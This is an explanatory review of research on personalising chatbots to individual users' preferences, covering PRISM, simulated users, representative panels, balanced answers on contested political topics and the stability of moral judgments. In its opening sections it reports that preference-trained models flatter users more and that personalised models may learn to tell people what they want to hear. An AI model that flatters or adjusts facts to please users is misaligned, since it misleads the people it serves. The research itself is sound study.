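People don't always prefer what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the responses for sycophancy, which means flattering users, agreeing too readily and avoiding disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 10, the trained models scored half a point higher than the others. They also scored 0.6 points higher on relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming to share the user's experiences or acting like a friend.

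Among responses with the same length and other traits, participants rated a response 2.3 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy. Specific, tailored advice had a larger effect, at 4.9 points. A model trained on these choices will therefore learn to flatter as well as to be specific.

The researchers combined the two trained models in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether participant vectors made flattery worse than pooled training did. There is good reason to worry that they could, because a pooled model has to please people who disagree and can't support everyone's politics at once, while a personalised model can learn that one user likes to hear that immigration is too high and another that it is too low. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalised models may learn to tell users what they most want to hear. Accuracy on target pairs can't detect this, because a model that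 has learned to flatter someone who enjoys flattery will predict that person's choices well.

Researchers therefore need separate tests for flattery. For example, they could ask the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite views and check whether the facts in the answer change.

### Simulated participants

Human tests are expensive, so many researchers use a language model to play the users. PRISM-X ran the same experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics and what they had written about their values and ideal chatbot. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

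| | Picked the participant's favourite of the four models |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The simulated users' estimates of the four models' overall popularity correlated almost perfectly with the real ones, although the version that read real conversations reversed the order of the two trained models. The simulated users were poor at predicting individuals' preferences, which is what personalisation requires. They also favoured whichever model came first. When it held its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, even though the order was random.

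Simulations are especially unsuitable for contested topics. When told to discuss something controversial, GPT-4o tended to choose safe policy debates such as remote work or universal basic income. Only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK.

A simulated test could also miss the danger of flattery. When a real participant became more flattering, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the reverse was also true. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less sycophantic. The real conversations could therefore escalate in a way the simulated ones did not.

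### Choosing among ready-made responses

A company could also personalise a chatbot without retraining it, by getting answers from several models and showing each user the one they are most likely to prefer. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much this could help. They fitted a formula for people's choices to 115,396 comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The formula scores each response on its accuracy, as rated by an LLM judge, its style, including length, tables and emoji, and which model wrote it. The weights on these factors can differ between people.

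They then used the formula to create 1,000 simulated users and choose among ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts. They compared each selected answer with the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average. The selected answers had a predicted win rate of 54% when the system was given only the prompt and the answers, and 65% when it was also given the user's tastes. In a separate simulation, the system had to learn those tastes from the user's choices, and its win rate reached 60% after 40 comparisons.

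Some of this gain came from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini, choosing among them by the user's tastes still gave a 61% win rate. Generating ten answers to every question is also expensive. When the system had to pick a model without any answers to compare, using the prompt and tastes learned from 40 choices, the win rate fell to 54%.

Describing the user's tastes to Gemini in a short instruction worked about as well as choosing among ten models, with a win rate of 68% on a smaller set of prompts. The simulated instructions stated exactly which features the user liked, and the formula then rewarded those same features, so this result may not contradict PRISM-X, in which personal information in the prompt made responses less popular. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the formula rewards a link whether or not it works. If links had no value in the formula,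 the win rate would have been 61%.

Irrelevant personal details can also make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that turn a neutral question, such as one about the time value of money, into personal advice based on the user's profile. An instruction such as "use tables" avoids this problem because it changes only the presentation.

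The same formula defined the users' tastes, chose their answers and decided which answer won, with no new human votes, so the 65% figure shows what personalisation would achieve if the formula were right. Fradkin and colleagues also assume that each user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. Arena rarely links votes by the same person over time, so some apparent differences between users may really be one user wanting different things on different days. PRISM follows each participant across several conversations, so it is better suited to telling the two apart, although it has far fewer people.

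The study also mostly measures style. It estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table. Preferences like these may be easier to learn from a few dozen choices than views on euthanasia, which matter only when the subject comes up.

### Training on a representative panel

Developers building one model for everyone can also use pairs linked to participants to control whose preferences count. Sana and colleagues used sortition, the lottery method for choosing citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM participants. The panel roughly matched the US population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Their lottery maximises the smallest chance of selection, so people from scarce groups aren't left with almost no chance.

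They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on the panel's pairs using DPO, and other copies on different selections from PRISM:

| Training data | People | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of joining the panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| The panel | 145 | 5,737 |

The test used a public "constitution" of 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that principle.

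The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, despite being trained on a tenth as much data, and beat the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models.

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative data brings a model closer to the public's values, but the weak result for weighting makes this less certain. They prove that the weighted training penalty equals the average penalty across all the panels the lottery could draw, so if representativeness caused most of the improvement, weighting should have worked nearly as well as the panel. The panel's advantage may instead come from the particular people drawn, or from training on a small dataset. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its pairs about 20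 times, while the model trained on everyone went through its own pairs twice. Shorter training for the panel and US-sample models narrowed the gaps slightly but didn't change the order.

Drawing several panels and comparing them with groups of 145 people chosen without quotas would help to separate these explanations. Also, only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK study. The panel matched the US on the share of people in each religion or age group, but a British Christian and an American one may want different things from a chatbot.

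## What the data show about values on contested topics

Kirk and colleagues published PRISM with three case studies, which examined who raises which topics, how the ranking of models depends on who is rating and what they discuss, and who benefits when one group picks a model for everyone. The 21 models date from 2023 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so it no longer matters much which model won, but the findings about people remain more relevant.

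### Who raises which topics

Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by meaning. It found 22 topics and left about 30% of the prompts unsorted. Conversations guided towards controversy produced more prompts about abortion, gender identity, and Israel and Palestine. Those guided towards values produced more about religion, relationships and work. Kirk and colleagues counted these prompts on contested topics:

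| Topic | Opening prompts | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Religion and spirituality | 441 | 5.5% |
| Elections and political parties | 401 | 5.0% |
| Israel and Palestine | 320 | 4.0% |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | 286 | 3.6% |
| Climate change | 193 | 2.4% |
| Abortion | 158 | 2.0% |
| Immigration | 131 | 1.6% |
| Death and killing, including euthanasia and the death penalty | 119 | 1.5% |

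The counts partly reflect the news at the time, since people took part only weeks after the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. They are also small. At most 158 of the 1,396 participants opened a conversation in the abortion group, so PRISM contains little direct evidence of how the other 89% judge answers about abortion. Even if all 158 saw four responses, their first turns would yield only 948 pairs, including ties.

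For each topic, the researchers estimated how a participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion affected the chance of raising it, after controlling for the type of conversation. Of these effects, 11% were statistically significant, at a threshold that about 1% would pass by chance alone. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Black participants raised climate change less often than white participants. People born in the United States raised abortion more often than people from any other region. Most of the effects were too small to detect, which fits the finding that demographics predicted preferences poorly.

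People from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random groups of participants would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People still preferred different responses when their prompts were this similar, so different questions can't explain all the disagreement in PRISM. However, the software drew each person's models at random, so these 14 people weren't all rating the same answers, and they are too few to show whether believers and non-believers want different answers.

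### How rankings change with place and topic

The second case study ranked the models using only first turns from the balanced subset of 1,246 people. Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into wins and losses between models, treating gaps of up to five points as ties. They then imagined someone moving randomly between models, but more often towards those that win. A model's score is the share of time this person would spend on it, so beating a strong rival counts for more than beating a weak one.

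Command, a model from the company Cohere, came first overall, and GPT-4 came ninth. The order changed with the subject and the participants:

- Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversy but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.
- Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States than it did overall.
- The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places among participants from Asia.
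- A small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants from Africa.

Some of this movement is probably noise. In repeated random samples of 100 people, support was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so a group of that size can't rank them reliably. The regional groups are also unusual samples of their regions.

The GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in votes from Chatbot Arena, and some open models did better. Arena's users ask more about coding and other practical tasks, and they are different people with different reasons for taking part. A developer who relied on Arena's ranking might therefore pick a poor model for conversations about religion or immigration.

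Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, ran a larger comparison in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, with 28 newer models and 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose a topic, sent each message to two unnamed models at once, and then said which was better. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

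Politics may still matter on contested topics, because Petrova and colleagues report differences averaged over all conversations. Participants could talk about anything, and someone's party is unlikely to affect which recipe they prefer. Thousands of chats about other things could therefore hide a large political divide over answers about abortion. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so small differences in opinion can move a model several places.

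### When one group chooses for everyone

For the third case study, Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from PRISM's US sample. They also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 or over. Each group chose the model with its highest average rating. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole sample and the people left out of the group, using its average rating and the share of people shown it in a first turn who rated it highest. They repeated this with the UK sample.

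Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the whole sample badly. In the US sample, groups of men also tended to choose models that suited the sample as a whole less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of white people seemed to choose models that suited the US sample slightly better on average than mixed groups' choices, but suited non-white participants less well. White people are the largest group in the sample, so a model that pleases them can raise the average while making things worse for others.

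No model was the top choice of more than 45% of the US participants who saw it. Four equally popular models would each be the top choice 25% of the time, so 45% is a strong result for one model, but most people who saw the most popular model still preferred another on their screen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. Careless ratings explain part of the result, because even a model that everyone truly liked best would lose some first turns to them. The figure also describes 2023 models giving their usual answers, so it doesn't measure how many people a carefully written answer could satisfy.

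### Separating values from style

To find out what drove the ratings, Kirk and colleagues read conversations in which Command competed with GPT-4, formed hypotheses and tested them on all the responses. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question such as "Would you like to know more?" raised scores. Line breaks, refusals and disclaimers in which the model says it has no personal opinions lowered scores, though disclaimers did so less than refusals.

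Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The other 94% can't all be attributed to values, because it also reflects how accurate an answer was, how hard the prompt was, careless slider movements and differences in scale use. Raj's estimates suggest that nearly a fifth of the variation a shared reward model leaves unexplained comes from some people rating everything higher than others do.

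Refusals and disclaimers are also hard to classify as style. A participant who asks whether abortion is wrong may give a low score to a model that declines to take sides because they find the reply unhelpful, or because they believe a chatbot should answer moral questions. The second reason is a value, but it concerns chatbots rather than abortion.

Participants also chose their own prompts, so differences between groups' ratings can reflect what they asked about as well as which answers they prefer. One prompt in PRISM's abortion group describes abortion as killing an innocent baby and calls for a ban. Another asks for the arguments on each side. A third reads, "I need access to an abortion. Does this make me a bad person?" The person who sent the third prompt might rate a warm, reassuring answer highly, while the person who sent the second might find the same tone irritating. If more women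 sent prompts like the third, a researcher could find that women prefer warm answers about abortion, even if men in the same position would prefer them too. Comparing people within the same topic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

PRISM doesn't record whether a participant thinks abortion should be legal, so researchers comparing the two sides have to guess from the prompts or from the participant's description of their values. Zhang and colleagues found that the model responses were also often too similar in values to reveal much about this kind of difference.

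*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to read a set of pairs and write a short list of principles that would explain people's choices. The paper applied this method to two groups of PRISM participants whose taste in models differed from the average. The principles for one group mostly favoured concise answers, while those for the other were more varied and often favoured more detail. This suggests that an apparent cultural difference can be a difference in preferred answer length, but the analysis used only 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, and didn't test the principles on new pairs.

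In the return study with PRISM's participants, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score how firmly each response committed to a position on a ten-point scale. After they controlled for length, flattery and other traits, firmness made no difference to the average rating, but each additional point raised a model's odds of ranking first by 7%. These averages cover every topic and could combine people who want a chatbot to give opinions with people who want it to stay neutral.

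### Approval of balanced and one-sided answers

A cleaner way to study disagreement is to show the same answers to people on opposite sides of an issue. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, did this for 20 US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and some strongly worded. GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each answered every question as they normally would. GPT also wrote one answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer made up of a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

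The researchers asked 7,434 people in the United States about four issues each. For each issue, participants stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This gave a total of 208,152 ratings.

The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement with a statement) to 1 (strong agreement), where 0.75 means agreement. The researchers recorded people's positions issue by issue, but grouped the sides as conservative and liberal to average across issues.

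| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People who disagreed about an issue often approved of the same answer. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the US constitution should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. Balanced answers scored less than 10% below answers that argued for the reader's own side. Their advantage over the models' usual answers is harder to interpret, because GPT was instructed to keep the balanced answers short and lay them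 out in a set way, and some readers may have liked the brevity.

Agreement was hardest to reach on abortion and healthcare. Conservatives scored balanced answers on abortion 26% lower than answers that argued their side, and liberals scored balanced answers on moving police funding to social services 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant responded to a balanced answer with, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." When the researchers asked whether answers were fair, though, balanced ones scored at most 2% lower on average than ones that took the reader's side.

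These ratings can't provide preference pairs because each participant read only one answer per issue and gave all seven ratings to that answer. The study can still compare groups because the researchers assigned the answers at random, so conservatives who read a balanced answer should resemble those who read a one-sided one.

Group averages don't show how many individuals would want a personalised answer. Conservatives' average approval falls from 0.74 for an answer on their side to 0.68 for a balanced one. This could happen if all of them liked the balanced answer slightly less, or if a quarter of them rated it a full step lower on the five-point scale and the rest rated both the same. In the second case, personalisation would matter only to that quarter. Having each person rate both answers would distinguish these cases and also provide pairwise data.

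The averages show that guessing a reader's side is risky. Averaged across the two sides, an answer that agrees with the reader scores 0.745, a balanced one scores 0.685, and one that disagrees scores 0.475. A chatbot that gave one-sided answers would therefore have to guess the user's side correctly about 78% of the time to match the balanced answer's score. Knowing a user's general politics might not be enough, because many participants took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the usual liberal-conservative divide.

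Approval may not be the right goal. Stray and colleagues want widely used chatbots to keep the trust of people who disagree with each other, and they argue that a shared source of information is better than a separate one for each camp. On that view, a small loss of approval is worth accepting, even where a personalised preference model could predict which one-sided answer each user would like best.

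### Choosing five statements about abortion

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, looked for a few statements that together represent a population's views on abortion. For the current version of the study, they surveyed 100 US residents in August 2024, chosen to reflect the country in gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants wrote about their views at length, and the survey took them a median of 26 minutes. They then rated how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating.

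Each participant rated all five statements on one contested topic, so their ratings provide up to ten within-person pairs. These pairs may not show how a participant wants a chatbot to respond. Someone who opposes abortion would rate a statement of the opposing view very low, but might still want a chatbot to explain that view accurately.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to write new statements and to predict how each participant would rate them. They built the set of five in rounds:

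1. Group participants with similar views and write a statement for each group.
2. Predict how every participant who does not yet have a statement would rate each one.
3. Choose the statement with the highest 20th-best predicted rating, which means that at least 20 people should like it that much.
4. Assign it to the 20 people with the highest predictions, set them aside, and repeat with the rest.

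The method aims to ensure that the set ignores no group of 20 or more people. A group is ignored if its members would all give some other statement at least, say, a 5, but each rated their assigned statement below 5. A simple vote on the best five statements could give all five places to the majority, whereas this method reserves one for any fifth of the population that shares a view. The researchers proved that the method achieves its aim if the language model's predictions and statements are perfect, which in practice they aren't.

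Three of the resulting statements clearly favoured abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship, and favoured reducing it by means other than the law. This broadly matches Pew Research Center polling, in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

A new sample of 100 people then rated these five statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in a single step from the same survey answers. For each set of five, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

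| | Set built in rounds | Set written in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who felt "exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| People who felt "excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| People who felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

Having 84 people in the top two categories is striking for such a divisive issue, especially since the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. But the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, which is bound to inflate the results for both sets. The simple method also did nearly as well as the elaborate one, so most of the success seems to come from offering five positions instead of one. A chatbot choosing a statement for a new user would not have that user's ratings and would sometimes choose wrongly.

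Five people in the fresh sample gave the top rating to a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement they were assigned. The statement they preferred was not in the set built in rounds. That set has five places, and a group of five people is too small to claim one. A larger set would give smaller minorities a place, but whoever chooses its size still has to decide how small a minority must be before it can be left out.

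The study also tested how well GPT-4o could predict individuals' ratings. The researchers gave it a participant's written answers and their ratings of four example statements, then asked it to predict their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-level scale. For pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently, its predictions put the two in the right order 87.4% of the time.

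This is far higher than the 64% that the best models reached on PersonalRewardBench's PRISM pairs, but the task was easier because the model had much more information about each person's views on the topic and the statements took openly different positions. When the model predicted a participant's rating of one statement in a pair, it was also given their rating of the other, so neither statement was fully held out. Even so, the result suggests that a few written paragraphs on abortion may reveal more about someone's preferences on abortion than conversations about recipes and work do.

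### How stable individual judgments are

If people change their minds from one day to the next, a single rating may reveal little about their values. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and a few cases appeared in every session with the details in a different order.

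The researchers defined stability as the share of repeats in which a person made their more common choice, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten repeats would be 80% stable. In the second and larger of two studies, which analysed data from 52 people, average stability was above 99% in each of the three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% in the three controversial cases.

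Individuals' consistency ranged from 50% to 100% on the controversial cases. Depending on the case, between 15 and 23 of the 52 people always chose the same patient, while three or four were barely more consistent than chance. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

These repeats can help separate firm disagreement from shared indecision. In one controversial case, 52.9% of all choices went to the first patient and 47.1% to the second. Average stability was 86.4%. It would have been about 60% if everyone had chosen at random, because 10 or 20 tosses of a fair coin rarely split exactly evenly. Most people therefore had a fairly steady view, but they disagreed about which patient to choose.

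On the controversial cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they followed it, so rushing alone doesn't explain the changes of mind. Choices were also less stable when the two patients were nearly equal on the factors the person seemed to care about. These close calls are a problem for training preference models because they reveal the most about how a person weighs one factor against another but are also the least reliable.

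Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and again did so more often when a case involved more trade-offs. More than 1,200 people had passed the attention checks, but most completed fewer than three sessions. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than average, so the true rate of change may be higher.

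Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers measured stability by whether someone repeated their answers and whether models fitted to that person's different sessions agreed. When they trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, errors usually grew with time since training. Personalised models could therefore serve some people well and others badly, even with the same amount of data about each person.

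Some changes may be improvements. Over the sessions, the more stable participants came to rely on fewer factors, perhaps because practice had clarified what mattered to them or because they were tired. A developer would want to learn from the later choices if practice was the cause, but from the earlier ones if it was fatigue. Keswani and colleagues found that it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

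Views on abortion or religion may be steadier than choices between imaginary patients, because many people have held them for years and built part of their lives around them. PRISM offers only indirect evidence. After two years, participants largely stood by their descriptions of an ideal chatbot, although 47% edited theirs, usually lightly. Someone with a steady view on abortion, or on how chatbots should behave, can still waver between two similar answers.

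The separate models in the kidney study also made fewer errors than a pooled model, although the pooled model was of a different type. Each person in that study had made at least 180 choices, all about the same eight facts. PRISM participants supplied far fewer pairs on much more varied subjects, and Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from individual scoring rules in the PRISM data.
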